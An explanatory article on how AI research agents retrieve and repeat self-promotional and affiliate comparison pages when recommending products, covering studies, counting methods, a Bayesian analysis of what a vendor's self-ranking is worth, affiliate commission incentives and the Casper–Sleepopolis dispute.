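# Self-promotional comparison pages and conflicts of interest in AI product recommendations

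## How an AI agent researches a purchase

An AI research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer with citations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way when web search is on, as do the AI answers above Google's ordinary results. People ask these agents what to buy, from headphones to accounting software. The web has many comparison pages, which rank or compare competing products, such as "best X" lists, "alternatives to X" pages and "X versus Y" pages. Often the publisher sells one of the products on the page. Other publishers earn a commission when a reader buys through their links. Both have a conflict of interest because they gain from recommending certain products, whether or not those are the best ones for the reader. An agent that repeats such a page's ranking gives the buyer the publisher's choice in neutral wording.

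About 30% of US consumers use AI tools to research, compare or decide on a purchase, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites Ready to Buy* (2026), which surveyed 19,122 people in April 2026 about the previous three months. Other estimates are higher. FashionUnited's *7 in 10 US consumers use AI to shop* gives one in its title and also cites an Adobe survey from March 2026 that found 39%. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries above search results, a more passive form of exposure. Among the AI users L.E.K. Consulting surveyed, comparing and narrowing down options made up 53% of the use, and this is the stage comparison pages target. Of these users, 94% said they checked the AI's output before buying. But 48% checked it with a search engine and 47% with reviews, where they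 may well find the same pages again.

### Training data and live search

A user might ask an AI agent for the best help desk software for a team of ten. This software collects customers' questions and assigns them to staff, and dozens of companies sell it.

A language model can answer from its training data, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Such an answer is only as recent as that text. It also comes without sources, because the model does not store a record of which page each piece of information came from. The training data may well have included vendors' lists, but readers cannot tell this from the answer.

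The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first finds documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input, and the model then uses that text to write its answer. Google says in its guide for website owners that its AI answers work this way: its ranking systems retrieve pages from the search index, and the response draws on those pages and links to them. The buyer gets fresher information and sources to check, but the answer depends on which pages the search returned.

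Claude searches the web when a question concerns current prices or products that may have changed, and answers directly when it concerns established facts, according to Anthropic's developer manual *Web search tool*. The help desk question should therefore trigger a search, but the rule does not always hold. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues put 300 consumer-electronics questions to several systems. Even with web access on, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at first returned no links for most of the questions about how something works and most of those a ready-to-buy shopper would ask. It apparently did not have this problem with comparative questions, such as "best budget headphones".

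A model that searches the web also still draws on its training data. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had a search-enabled version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, collect web snippets on ranking questions such as "best SUVs to buy in 2025". They then gave the snippets to GPT-4o and asked for a ranked list. For well-known products, 16% of the items in the lists appeared in none of the snippets. The snippets nearly always supported listing Toyota and Honda, but GPT-4o often listed Cadillac and Infiniti without any such support.

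The same experiment suggests that rankings depend more on the retrieved text when the training data has little on a subject. Shuffling the order of the snippets moved items by an average of 2.30 places for well-known subjects and 4.15 places for obscure ones, such as family law firms in Toronto. Swapping two names throughout the snippets moved items by 2.60 and 4.63 places, respectively. The swap is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling alone moved items almost as far, but items moved further for obscure subjects in both tests. Help desk software probably falls in between, because Zendesk is famous but most of its smaller competitors are not.

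### Queries and search results

If the agent searches, the model usually writes several related queries at once instead of sending the user's sentence to the search engine unchanged. Google calls this query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The help desk request might produce "best help desk software small business 2026", "help desk software pricing comparison" and "Zendesk alternatives".

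Those phrases resemble the titles of comparison pages, which gives a publisher with a stake in the sale its first chance to influence the research. Although a vendor cannot know what a particular buyer will type, it can guess the queries a model will derive from the buyer's request and publish a page to match each one.

Seer Interactive's *The Proof*, a post by a marketing agency, includes some real ChatGPT queries. When asked for an agency good at both search optimization and paid advertising, ChatGPT used to search for "top seo agency" and "best ppc companies" and merge the lists it found. The agency reports that with version 5.5, many queries instead contained brand names, such as "Seer Interactive GEO research" (GEO, or generative engine optimization, is work on web content so that AI answers cite or recommend a brand). Some queries restricted the search to a single company's website.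 Such queries are unlikely to return a rival's listicle (a comparison page in the form of a list article), but they lead to the named company's own site, which is also a biased source. Seer Interactive is itself one of the brands named in the queries, so its view that the change rewards real reputation deserves some caution.

Each query goes to a search index, a stored and ranked collection of web pages, which returns a batch of results. A result typically consists of a title, an address and a snippet or longer piece of the page's text. Anthropic's version contains the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content, but has no field for the author, the site's owner or any commercial tie to the products on the page. A model could still infer that a vendor wrote a list if the site's name matches one of the products. This doesn't work for an affiliate comparison page, whose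 publisher earns commissions, because the site's name doesn't match any of the products.

Titles seem to matter a good deal at this stage. Overthink Group (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity which options to consider for niche software purchases, and 70.8% of the citations went to pages with "best" or a similar word in the title. For 46.3% of all citations, the title had both such a word and the year 2026.

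A buyer who repeats an AI agent's search on Google will mostly find different websites. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 ranking questions on ten consumer topics and compared the sites each AI system cited with those in Google's first ten results. Of all the sites in the two sets combined, the share that appeared in both averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity. Gemini averaged only 11.1%, even though it uses Google's own search.

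### Opening the pages

The agent picks some pages from the results to read in full. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the actions available to its models: run a search, open a page, and look for a passage within a page. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, when Claude opens an address it receives the text of the page, usually with its title, and the time of retrieval. The owner is again not identified separately, so at this stage the model can learn about the publisher only from the address and the text, for instance from a byline, an "our product" in the third paragraph, or a notice about commissions.

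That notice may never reach the model. The tool can cut off a long page at a set length. Newer versions also let Claude write code to filter the page so that only the parts relevant to the question enter its input. If the question is about help desk software, the filter could easily drop a sentence about how the publisher makes money.

Two further limits mainly affect vendors' own sites. Anthropic's tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a search result or an earlier page. This restriction guards against leaks of private data, but it also prevents Claude from guessing the address of a company's price list. The tool also does not support pages assembled by JavaScript, which is code that runs in the visitor's browser after the page has loaded. Pricing tables, with their switches between monthly and yearly plans, often depend on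 this code, while the text of an ordinary blog article is usually in the page from the start.

### The answer, its citations and its recommendations

The model now extracts claims from the pages (a price, a user limit, a verdict such as "best for small teams") and writes an answer around them. OpenAI's in-text citations show only the most relevant references, while a separate, often longer list contains every URL the model consulted. A comparison page can therefore influence the shortlist without being cited in the answer the buyer reads. Citations that do appear identify the publisher poorly. In Anthropic's format, a citation contains a URL, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text.

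Here is a short sample answer, with three invented products:

> For a team of ten, Alder is the best choice. It takes an afternoon to set up and costs $15 per person a month (source: "12 Best Help Desk Tools for 2026", Cedar company blog). Birch is cheaper but has no shared inbox.

A citation is a page that an AI answer lists or links as a source, and the only one here is the article on Cedar's blog. A mention is the appearance of a brand's name in the answer's text, favourable or not. Alder and Birch are both mentioned. A recommendation names a product as one the user should choose or consider, and only Alder is recommended. Cedar supplied the price and perhaps the verdict, yet the answer recommends a competitor's product. If Cedar had put itself first in its article and the model had followed that ranking, Cedar would have received all three. A vendor or researcher who counts only one of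 these learns little about the others.

### When the vendor's own page fails

The obvious source for a plain fact such as a price is the company that charges it. In June 2026 David Kaufman, founder of the analytics firm Siteline, published a benchmark of how often an agent manages to use that source, which the marketing news site PPC Land describes in detail. Kaufman took 100 leading business software products, 20 in each of five categories, and asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the monthly price and main features of every public plan for each product. Across 534 sessions, the median session took about 32 seconds and three searches or page fetches, and cost 24 cents.

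In 30% of the sessions, the agent hit at least one access error, such as a blocked or broken page. In those sessions, 58% of the content came from third parties, compared with 12% in sessions without an error. In 5% of all sessions, the agent abandoned the vendor's site and used only other sources. Vendors also disclosed no price on any plan for 14% of the products, and for 30% of customer support products.

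When the agent researched Zendesk's help desk software, for example, it opened the pricing page but did not receive the table of plans, which JavaScript builds. It then tried a page comparing the plans, and that failed too. The agent took its information instead from two blog posts, one on Hiver's site and one on Featurebase's. Both companies sell customer support software, so the agent seems to have priced Zendesk from its competitors' blogs. The session cost 51 cents. The session for Linear, a project management tool with a readable pricing page, cost 11 cents and required no outside source.

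Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* notes that Siteline sells agent analytics and a tool for making websites readable to agents, so the firm profits from the finding that many are not. The test also covers only one model and one task. Its comparison of 58% with 12% does not isolate the effect of errors, since sites that block agents may differ in other ways from sites that admit them. The error count also misses part of the problem. Zendesk had no formal access errors in any session, yet the agent still took 60% of the content from third parties. The percentages measure where the content came from, not whether the prices were right.

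Kaufman repeated the exercise with Kevin Indig, who writes a newsletter on search marketing. *Where AI agents get stuck on your site* (Indig, 2026) describes three tasks for each of 100 products, with five runs per task. The vendor's own pages received 99% of the citations on integrations and on security, and 84% on pricing. Access errors occurred in 7% of all runs, compared with 30% in June. The mix of tasks explains at most part of this difference, because even if every error had occurred in a pricing run, the error rate for pricing would have been 21%. Errors had much the same effect as before. Agents cited third parties in 77% of the pricing runs with an access error and in 17% of those without.

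The agent cited a third party for pricing in 45% of runs when the vendor published no price, and in 18% when it did. Of the 580 third-party citations on pricing, Indig classified 46% as directories and review sites such as G2 and Capterra, 2% as app stores and partner pages, and 52% as "editorial" pages. The editorial group includes company blogs and comparison guides as well as media articles, so the count doesn't show how many of those roughly 300 citations went to a publisher with a stake in the sale.

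## What makes a comparison page self-promotional, and what its ranking is worth as evidence

A comparison page is self-promotional if its publisher sells one of the products on it and favours that product. Cedar's "12 Best Help Desk Tools for 2026", the invented source in the sample answer above, would qualify if Cedar had put its own tool first. A vendor can also favour its product without ranking it, for instance by giving it a "top pick" label, the longest entry or the first spot in an unnumbered list.

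A self-promotional comparison page promotes the seller's product but looks like a review of the whole market. An ordinary product page also promotes the seller's product, but it doesn't claim to cover the competition. An advertisement runs in space the seller has paid for, usually under a label. Most readers know how to judge ordinary product pages and advertisements.

Affiliate comparison pages look much like self-promotional ones. B2B Reviews, for example, recommends fifteen property management products under a notice that it may earn money when readers click on partners' links. An affiliate publisher wants a sale but may not mind which product the reader buys if the commissions are similar.

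An independent tester doesn't benefit from one result more than another. Testers also publish numbered lists, and PPC Land's *Explaining listicles* (2026) treats independence from the ranked products, rather than format, as what matters. Signs of real testing are easier to spot than independence. RTINGS's *ExpressVPN VPN Review* (2025) has a test date, a version number for the method and uneven scores, from 8.6 for security down to 4.4 for policies and practices. (A VPN, or virtual private network, hides a user's internet address by routing traffic through another server.) But a publisher can test carefully and still earn commissions, so signs of testing aren't enough to show that it is independent.

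### How researchers count these pages

Anyone who wants to count self-promotional pages needs a rule that works on thousands of them, and the published rules differ.

*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), a study by the analytics firm Peec AI, defines a self-promotional listicle as one in which a brand ranks itself as the top solution. But Wells used a broader detection method, matching each site's domain name with the brands recommended in the list, so a list on zapier.com that recommends Zapier counts even if Zapier comes eighth. A summary on Peec AI's documentation site repeats only the narrow definition, so anyone who relies on it will mistake the results for a count of vendors that rank themselves first.

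In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, the search analyst Lily Ray counts a list as self-promotional only if the company ranks itself first. Ray uses Google to search a company's blog for pages with "best" in the title and the text "1." followed by the company's name. This is quick, but it depends on the page's layout. In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study by the marketing software firm Ahrefs, Allsopp (2025) recorded positions by hand because many lists have no clean numbered headings.

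Scrunch, another analytics firm, also counts a page as self-promotional only if the publisher ranks itself first. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the firm checked by hand 30 pages it had classified as self-promotional and found that 29 were correct. That is encouraging, but with a sample of 30, the true accuracy could be as low as about 83%. The control group is a bigger worry. It consists of 1,033 comparisons whose publishers sell nothing on the list. That rule excludes vendors but not affiliate sites, which also have conflicts of interest.

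Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* labels each page by who wrote it and what kind of page it is. The vendor's own product ranks first in 87% of the lists it classifies as self-promotional. A definition of self-promotion that requires first place would therefore miss about one in eight of these lists.

Kevin Indig's newsletter, Growth Memo, also requires the page to compare the vendor's product with genuine alternatives. Of 434 lists on the sites of companies that sell to businesses, only 83 met this condition. In 62 of those, the vendor put its own product first, labelled it "Best Overall" or "Top Pick", or made it the first substantive recommendation. One can therefore use the same data to report that 75% of vendors' comparisons are self-promotional or that 14% of vendors' lists are.

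| Working rule | Used by | What it counts | What it misses or miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name matches a recommended brand | Wells | Any list in which a vendor recommends its own product, at any rank | Misses sister companies and products named differently from the site, such as Jira on atlassian.com; includes vendors that rank themselves low |
| Vendor ranks itself first | Ray, Scrunch | The plainest cases | Misses unranked lists and sister companies |
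| A label for each page's author and type | Minuttia and Convex Works | Vendors' lists with or without a first place | Misses ownership and payments that the page does not reveal |
| Own product first or top pick, among genuine alternatives | Growth Memo | Vendors that favour themselves in a real comparison | Takes a reader's judgement on every page, so samples stay small |

None of these rules detects a payment. An earlier issue of Growth Memo records the type of owner and the incentive separately, with "unclear" as an option for the incentive. It also notes that companies sometimes secretly pay for a place in a supposedly objective list.

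### Hard cases

Allsopp found that DoorLoop, which sells software to landlords, ranked itself seventh in its own list of rental management software. Domain matching counts this page as self-promotional, but a rule that requires the publisher to rank itself first does not. DoorLoop has a conflict of interest, but ranking itself seventh is not favouritism, so the page isn't self-promotional unless its text favours DoorLoop in some other way.

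Ahrefs has a policy of stating in its comparison posts that it is recommending its own product. This is unusual; according to Allsopp, who works there, almost every company writes about itself in the third person on such pages. The disclosure lets readers discount the ranking, but a list that puts Ahrefs first is still self-promotional because Ahrefs chose the order and stood to gain from it.

Nike might publish "The Best Winter Sneakers" and fill it with Nike shoes. Domain matching could flag this page too, but it includes no competing products, so it is a product page in list form rather than a comparison.

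Self-promotion is harder to see when a review site and the product it recommends have different names but the same owner. The review site vpnMentor belongs to Kape Technologies, which also owns ExpressVPN, CyberGhost and Private Internet Access. vpnMentor states that its rankings "may also take into consideration the common ownership", and all nine staff members profiled on its "about" page name ExpressVPN or CyberGhost as their favourite VPN. The definition should treat companies under one owner as one publisher, so a vpnMentor list that favours a Kape product is self-promotional.

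*These VPN "Review" Websites are Actually Owned by VPNs* (Lekander, 2021) compares vpnMentor's top five before and after Kape bought the site in March 2021. Kape's own VPNs moved up, CyberGhost from fourth to second and Private Internet Access from fifth to third, while NordVPN and Surfshark, previously first and third, dropped out of the top five. ExpressVPN took first place, but Kape's plan to buy it became public only in September, so ownership may not explain the whole reshuffle. Lekander's own site, RestorePrivacy, earns commissions and recommends NordVPN, one of the two that dropped out.

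Ray reports that companies in the same industry increasingly agree to promote one another in their lists. If each company still ranks itself first, both pages are self-promotional regardless of the deal, which affects only the lower entries. If a vendor leaves itself out and ranks its partner first, the page falls outside the definition and no rule in the table would flag it, even though the vendor receives mentions in return for the ranking.

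The agency Grow and Convert, which writes product lists for vendors, argues that such pages need not be misleading. Its article on trucking management software opens with its client, Toro, and explains why the product suits companies that haul bulk goods. The article doesn't call Toro the best, rank the products or claim to have tested them. But the agency also advises vendors to discuss their own product first because fewer readers see what comes further down. That placement favours the vendor's product, so the page counts as self-promotional here, though it may still be honest, as the agency argues.

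### Conflict of interest and falsehood

A publisher has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain from what it recommends. Readers can establish this without checking the page's claims, but they would have to check them to know whether the advice is right.

ExpressVPN may well deserve a high place on vpnMentor. Tom's Guide's *Who really owns your VPN*, which is unflattering about Kape, reports that ExpressVPN did well in the magazine's own tests and suits beginners. A conflict of interest also doesn't always decide the ranking. In 2021 PCMag's parent company owned IPVanish and several other VPNs, and Lekander found none of them on PCMag's list of the best VPNs.

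A conflict of interest affects some claims more than others. A vendor probably states its own price correctly, since buyers will see it at the checkout, but they have no such check on a claim like "best for small teams." When a vendor ranks itself first, that is weak evidence that its product is the best, because it would probably have done so anyway.

### What a first place is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more often the evidence turns up when the belief is true than when it is false. The rates below are illustrative because the counts above don't separate good products from weak ones.

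Suppose there are 100 software categories with ten products each, and one product in each category is the best for a certain buyer. Before reading anything, the buyer gives each product a 10% chance of being the best in its category. All 1,000 vendors publish comparison pages. The 100 vendors with the best products rank themselves first 95% of the time, which makes 95 pages, and the other 900 do so 85% of the time, which makes 765. If the buyer opens one of these 860 pages, the chance that the product ranked first is the best one is 95 in 860, or about 11%, which is one percentage point higher than before reading the page.

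Suppose an independent tester names the best product as a winner 60% of the time and any other given product 5% of the time. Over the same 100 categories, the tester would name 60 correct winners and 45 wrong ones. The total is 105 because a few categories have ties. The chance that a winner is the best product is therefore 60 in 105, or about 57%.

The calculation is shorter with odds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

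The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the evidence appears when the belief is true, divided by the rate when it is false. For the vendor this is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. For the tester it is 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, these ratios give the same 11% and 57%. A vendor that has the best product almost always says so, while the tester misses the best product 40% of the time. The tester's verdict is still much stronger evidence because the tester seldom picks a given product when it isn't the best.

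The 85% is close to the 87% in Minuttia and Convex Works' data, but the 87% mixes good and bad products and covers only pages already classed as self-promotional. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 85%. If weaker vendors ranked themselves first only 60% of the time, a first-place ranking would still raise the buyer's estimate to only 15%.

Modesty would be more informative than boasting under the original rates. Only 5 of the 100 best products and 135 of the other 900 would lack a first place on their own vendor's page, so the estimate for such a product falls from 10% to under 4%. I wouldn't apply this to

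This may judge DoorLoop too strictly, though. DoorLoop says it came first in a 2026 ranking by the software directory Software Advice, based on more than 700 user reviews. A vendor might also accept a low place in its own list to look trustworthy.

### Praise of a rival

The same vendor's page can be better evidence about other companies' products, because a vendor has an obvious reason to praise itself and usually has a reason not to praise a competitor. Suppose, again for illustration, that a vendor gives a rival second place 30% of the time when that rival is the best product and 8% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3.75, so a second-place ranking raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the rival is best from 10% to about 29%, which makes it much stronger evidence than the vendor's first-place ranking of itself.

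Research on newspapers suggests that readers reason this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements of political candidates influenced voters less when the endorsement matched the newspaper's known leaning. In the race between Bush and Gore, the Dallas Morning News's predictable endorsement of Bush won over less than 1% of its readers, according to a Brown University release about the research, *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011). The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore, which the researchers' model had given a probability of only 35%, won over about 3%. These figures don't show which endorsements were right.

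American evidence law relies on a similar idea. Courts may admit some second-hand statements that were so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), which concerned statements that expose the speaker to prosecution, judges must assess each remark separately. Appearing next to a confession doesn't make a self-serving remark more credible. Likewise, a vendor's fairness to a competitor is no reason to believe the vendor's claims about itself.

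In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray describes lists of help desk software by two smaller vendors, Pylon and Crisp. Pylon ranks itself first and Crisp promotes itself, but both also recommend Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout. By the reasoning above, a buyer learns more from those three recommendations than from Pylon's first place.

How much more a competitor's listing counts as evidence depends on why the vendor included it. A list of help desk tools without Zendesk would look odd, and a vendor that wants to appear in searches for "Zendesk alternatives" has to mention Zendesk, so the mention is mainly evidence that Zendesk is well known. A vendor can also leave out its closest competitor and praise products for customers the vendor doesn't serve. If two vendors have agreed to promote each other, the praise isn't against their interest.

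### Why ten lists are not ten votes

An AI research agent usually reads several pages. Agreement among them looks like confirmation, and it would be if the pages came from independent testers. If two testers with the rates above named the same winner and their errors were unrelated, the buyer's estimate would rise from 10% to 94%.

If ten competing vendors each rank themselves first, their lists don't help identify the best product. The chance of seeing all ten lists is the same whichever product is best, because the best product's vendor had a 95% chance of ranking itself first and the other nine each had an 85% chance. Each product's chance of being the best is therefore back at 10%.

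Ten lists by one vendor are more likely to mislead than one. The last nine add almost no evidence, because the vendor's policy of ranking itself first explains them all. Someone who treated all ten as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.12 ten times and arrive at about 25%. PPC Land cites an analysis that found 249 "alternatives" lists on the blog of ClickUp, a project management company, all ranking ClickUp first. Treating those as independent would lead to near certainty.

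A company can also pay to appear, or to rank higher, in someone else's comparison. This is called pay-for-placement, and one buyer can use it to get into lists on different websites. Listicle Liaison runs 13 review and ranking sites and sells inclusion from $99 a month. NicheRanker's *AI Visibility Brand Mentions* advertises ten "#1 Ranked" placements in top-ten lists for $500. An agent that compares domain names would mistake that single purchase for agreement among up to ten publishers.

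Agreement among vendors about a rival is more promising as evidence. Penn (2026), in *Stop Boosting Your Competitors*, imagines four vendors, A, C, H and K, that each publish a list with themselves at the top. All four lists also include company D, which has published nothing. D now has four mentions, more than any of the vendors that wrote the lists. Since the four compete with one another, their agreement on D is better evidence than four lists by A would be. But they may have copied D from the same review site, or from each other. According to PPC Land, Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results mention "best" lists assembled from existing reviews with little original content. If all four vendors copied D from the same review, their mentions count as only one recommendation, made by the original reviewer.

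## How vendors and affiliate sites profit from comparison pages

When a vendor ranks itself first, buyers learn little about which product is best, but the vendor may still sell more. Alder, the invented help desk tool, costs $15 per person a month, so a team of ten pays $1,800 a year. If Alder's maker spends $500 on an article called "Best Help Desk Software for Small Teams" and the article brings in one team of that size, the team's payments cover the cost in less than four months.

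### What a vendor gains

The vendor writes a comparison page for each query it expects and ranks its own product at or near the top. The page then needs little upkeep beyond updating the year in the title. If an AI agent finds the page and follows its ranking, the buyer sees the vendor's name when choosing a product.

How closely a page matches the user's question seems to affect AI citations more than most of the page's other features do. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gathered 158,099 AI answers to commercial questions, with 468,037 citations. They compared pages within the same website, so that differences in reputation between sites couldn't distort the result, and found that pages whose titles and paragraphs matched the questions people ask received more citations. A vendor that titles a page "best X for Y" is matching those questions about as closely as it can.

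Until recently, few vendors published such pages. In BuzzStream's 2026 interview *AI Search Tactics That Will Bite You Later with Lily Ray*, Ray recalls that clients used to be unwilling to call themselves the best. Ray thinks most brands were uncomfortable showing openly biased content to human readers. As a result, hardly any pages answered many narrow questions. If nobody has tested help desk software for veterinary clinics, a vendor's list may be the only page that fits the query.

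Lesser-known vendors have the most to gain. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) points out that AI search draws on largely different sites from ordinary search, so sellers with poor Google rankings may get a second chance. The research paper *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) advises brands to publish "best X for Y" guides and detailed product comparisons.

Because each extra page costs little, some companies publish many. Ray told BuzzStream about one company with 2,000 self-promotional lists and another whose 300-page site included 70 pages comparing its brand with competitors.

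### Buyers who arrive through AI

Shopify, which runs the software behind many online shops, has published lists that rank itself first. It reported that visits to its merchants' shops from AI services were 197% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while visits from unpaid search results were 12% higher, according to Goodwin (2026), in *Shopify*. Search remained the largest source of visits, but in categories that people research heavily, visitors from AI bought at about twice the rate of visitors from search.

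The growth rates make AI look like a bigger source of visits than it is. If a shop had 1,000 visits from search and 10 from AI a year earlier, at those rates it would gain 120 visits from search and only about 20 from AI. Growth may also be slowing, since PYMNTS's *AI Drove Orders on Shopify Up 13 Times in Q1* reports an eightfold rise in AI traffic for the first quarter. The higher purchase rate doesn't prove that AI persuades people to buy, because people who have narrowed their options with a chatbot are probably closer to buying.

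However, counting visits misses some of what a vendor gains. Ray cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in just 1% of visits. A buyer might read that Alder is the best choice, then type in Alder's address a week later and buy it. Alder's maker would gain a sale that Shopify's figures would not include as an AI referral.

### The surge of 2025

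To estimate when vendors began publishing these lists in large numbers, Ray had Claude search a collection of Google's AI answers for "best [X] software" pages on which a vendor ranks its own product, usually first. Claude found 184 pages from 146 brands. Ray dated each page's launch to the first month in which it received visitors from unpaid search results, according to Ahrefs. Launches rose sharply in 2025, which Ray connects with the boom in GEO.

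This method probably exaggerates the rise. The pages come from AI answers collected in 2026, so the sample leaves out older lists that vendors had deleted or that Google no longer used. A page may also have been online for months before anyone visited it.

Evidence from China has similar timing, though. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) studied a network of accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients. On the network's main accounts on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, listicles grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Chinese AI assistants were adding web search over the same period. Most of the growth came from new accounts. Among accounts active in both years, the median share rose only from 7% to 10%.

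### How an affiliate link pays

An affiliate site's link to a shop contains a code that identifies the site. When a reader clicks, the shop or an intermediary records the code, often in a cookie, a small file in the reader's browser. If the reader buys something, the shop can see which site earned the commission.

NHPR's *Reporter Pulls Blanket Off Cozy Ties Between Mattress Companies And Reviewers* (2017), an interview with the journalist David Zax, reports that the mattress maker Leesa paid reviewers $50 per sale, about 5% of the price of a $1,000 mattress. Zax found that some reviewers earned more than $1 million a year, which would require more than 20,000 sales at Leesa's rate.

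Commissions differ between products, which can affect the ranking. Suppose a site earns $100 per sale of product A and $30 per sale of product B, and that 3% of readers who click on A buy it, compared with 5% for B.

> earnings per click = commission × share of clicks that end in a sale

If the first place on the list attracts 1,000 clicks, A would bring 30 sales and earn the site $3,000 in commission, while B would bring 50 sales and earn it $1,500. Readers prefer B, but the site would earn twice as much by putting A first. B's maker could match A's $3,000 by raising its commission to $60 per sale, without changing the product.

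If both products paid $50, the site would earn $1.50 per click on A and $2.50 per click on B, so it would earn the most by ranking B, the readers' favourite, first. Equal commissions therefore remove the bias between products that pay, but they don't help even a very good product that pays nothing.

Comparison pages seldom give their commission rates, so neither the reader nor an AI agent can correct for differences between them. Zax told NHPR that a reviewer comparing two mattresses had no obligation to reveal that one maker paid $250 per sale and the other $50 or nothing. A site with regular readers has some reason to protect its reputation, but it has less reason if most visitors come from a search engine and never return.

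### Casper and Sleepopolis

Derek Hales founded the review site Sleepopolis in 2014 and earned commissions from several mattress companies. Casper was among the first of these companies to offer commissions, and it courted review sites, according to InsideHook's *The Story Behind Why Casper Sued a Mattress Blogger*. Casper later stopped paying Hales, and a series of disputes followed in 2016 and 2017.

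In April 2016 Casper sued Sleepopolis and two other review sites, according to Gizmodo's *Mattress Startup Casper Sued a Mattress Review Site*. Casper's *Amended Complaint* (2016) accuses Derek Hales, who ran Sleepopolis, of steering readers towards mattress makers that paid commissions and away from those that did not. The other two sites, Mattress Nerd and Sleep Sherpa, soon settled. Their negative reviews of Casper then disappeared, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Sketchy Mattress Review Websites*.

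Hales continued to contest the lawsuit, and in October 2016 a federal court in New York rejected most of Casper's claims under the Lanham Act, the federal law that covers false advertising (Tushnet, 2016, *Casper Sleep, Inc. v. Hales*). The court treated assessments of a mattress's comfort as opinions, even if money had influenced them, and noted that Hales had disclosed the referral fees in several places. But it found that some of the site's other statements could be false, such as the assurance that no manufacturer influenced any review.

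A claim under New York consumer law also survived. Casper alleged that Hales reviewed its mattresses favourably while Casper paid commissions and unfavourably once it stopped. According to Hales's site, Sleepopolis, all companies paid it nearly the same amount per referral. If so, Hales had little financial reason to favour one paying company over another, but a referral to any of them earned the site more than a referral to Casper.

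The case ended in a settlement, and Hales sold the site to the operator of a competing review site. Hales confirms in *Derek Hales History With Casper* that Casper lent the buyer the money. Gizmodo reported that new reviews praising Casper were replacing the old ones, and that many of the pages had disclosures.

Reviews of Casper became worse after the commissions stopped and better after the loan. This may suggest that money influenced the reviews, but the first change is Casper's allegation, competitors were releasing new mattresses in those years, and the new owner may have liked the Casper mattress. The court also said that money might not have influenced Hales's conclusions.

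Some mattress companies went further and had their own review sites. After Casper complained about two sites that it described as advertising for its competitor Amerisleep, the advertising industry's self-regulator recommended that Amerisleep discontinue or modify them, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD Recommends Amerisleep Discontinue or Modify 'Native Advertising' Websites SleepJunkie.org and SavvySleeper.org*. Casper also sued Nectar, which ran a site called SleepAuthority, but Norwood-Kelly and Esquenet (2020), in *SDNY Holds Ownership Disclosure on Review Website Sufficient*, report that Nectar's disclosure that it owned the site was enough to defeat the false advertising claim.

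### Affiliate pages in ordinary search

Affiliate pages were common in search results before AI agents began to read them. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran 7,392 queries like "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which returns Google's results. They saved the first 20 results for each query in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, and looked for links from nine large affiliate networks.

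Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the result pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo. The share was 2.35% in a collection of 200 million popular web pages, but most web pages have nothing to do with shopping. ChatNoir, a simple research search engine, is a better comparison because it answered the same queries from that collection. Its share was 18%, still considerably lower than the commercial engines' shares. The true shares are probably all higher, since the method misses private arrangements between reviewers and makers.

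Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links on average, and pages with such links tended to have more repetitive text. The correlation between rank and affiliate links is nearly perfect for the averages at each rank but weak for individual pages. Publishers who earn commissions have more reason to work on their rankings, so the correlation doesn't show that search engines reward affiliate links.

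Google's ranking updates reduced the number of affiliate links, but Bevendorff and colleagues found that the effect was mostly short-lived. Spam sites often disappeared after an update, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again.

### Famous names and paid places

Well-known publications have entered the same business. Bevendorff and colleagues looked at the 45 sites that were among the most frequent in the Startpage results at some point, and classified 14 as magazines or newspapers and only one as an authentic review site. Magazines were also the most common newcomers, which the researchers took as a hint that adding a low-quality review section to a respected publication is lucrative.

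The publication provides its name and its good standing with search engines. Its own staff may write the reviews, or an outside company may write them and share the commissions. Google has restricted some of these arrangements, but a familiar name still helps a lot in AI search. Ray reports that Google's AI answers to "best" queries have cited Forbes Advisor, the product advice section of Forbes, much more often since March 2026.

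AI search creates a problem for affiliate publishers that vendors don't have. If a buyer gets the recommendation from an AI answer and goes straight to the shop, they never click the affiliate link, and the publisher earns nothing. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) proposes in *How Publishers Can Monetize AI Visibility* that publishers instead sell brands the influence they have on AI answers.

Pay-for-placement already works without a click. The publisher keeps its fixed fee whether or not anyone buys, and it doesn't even need human readers.

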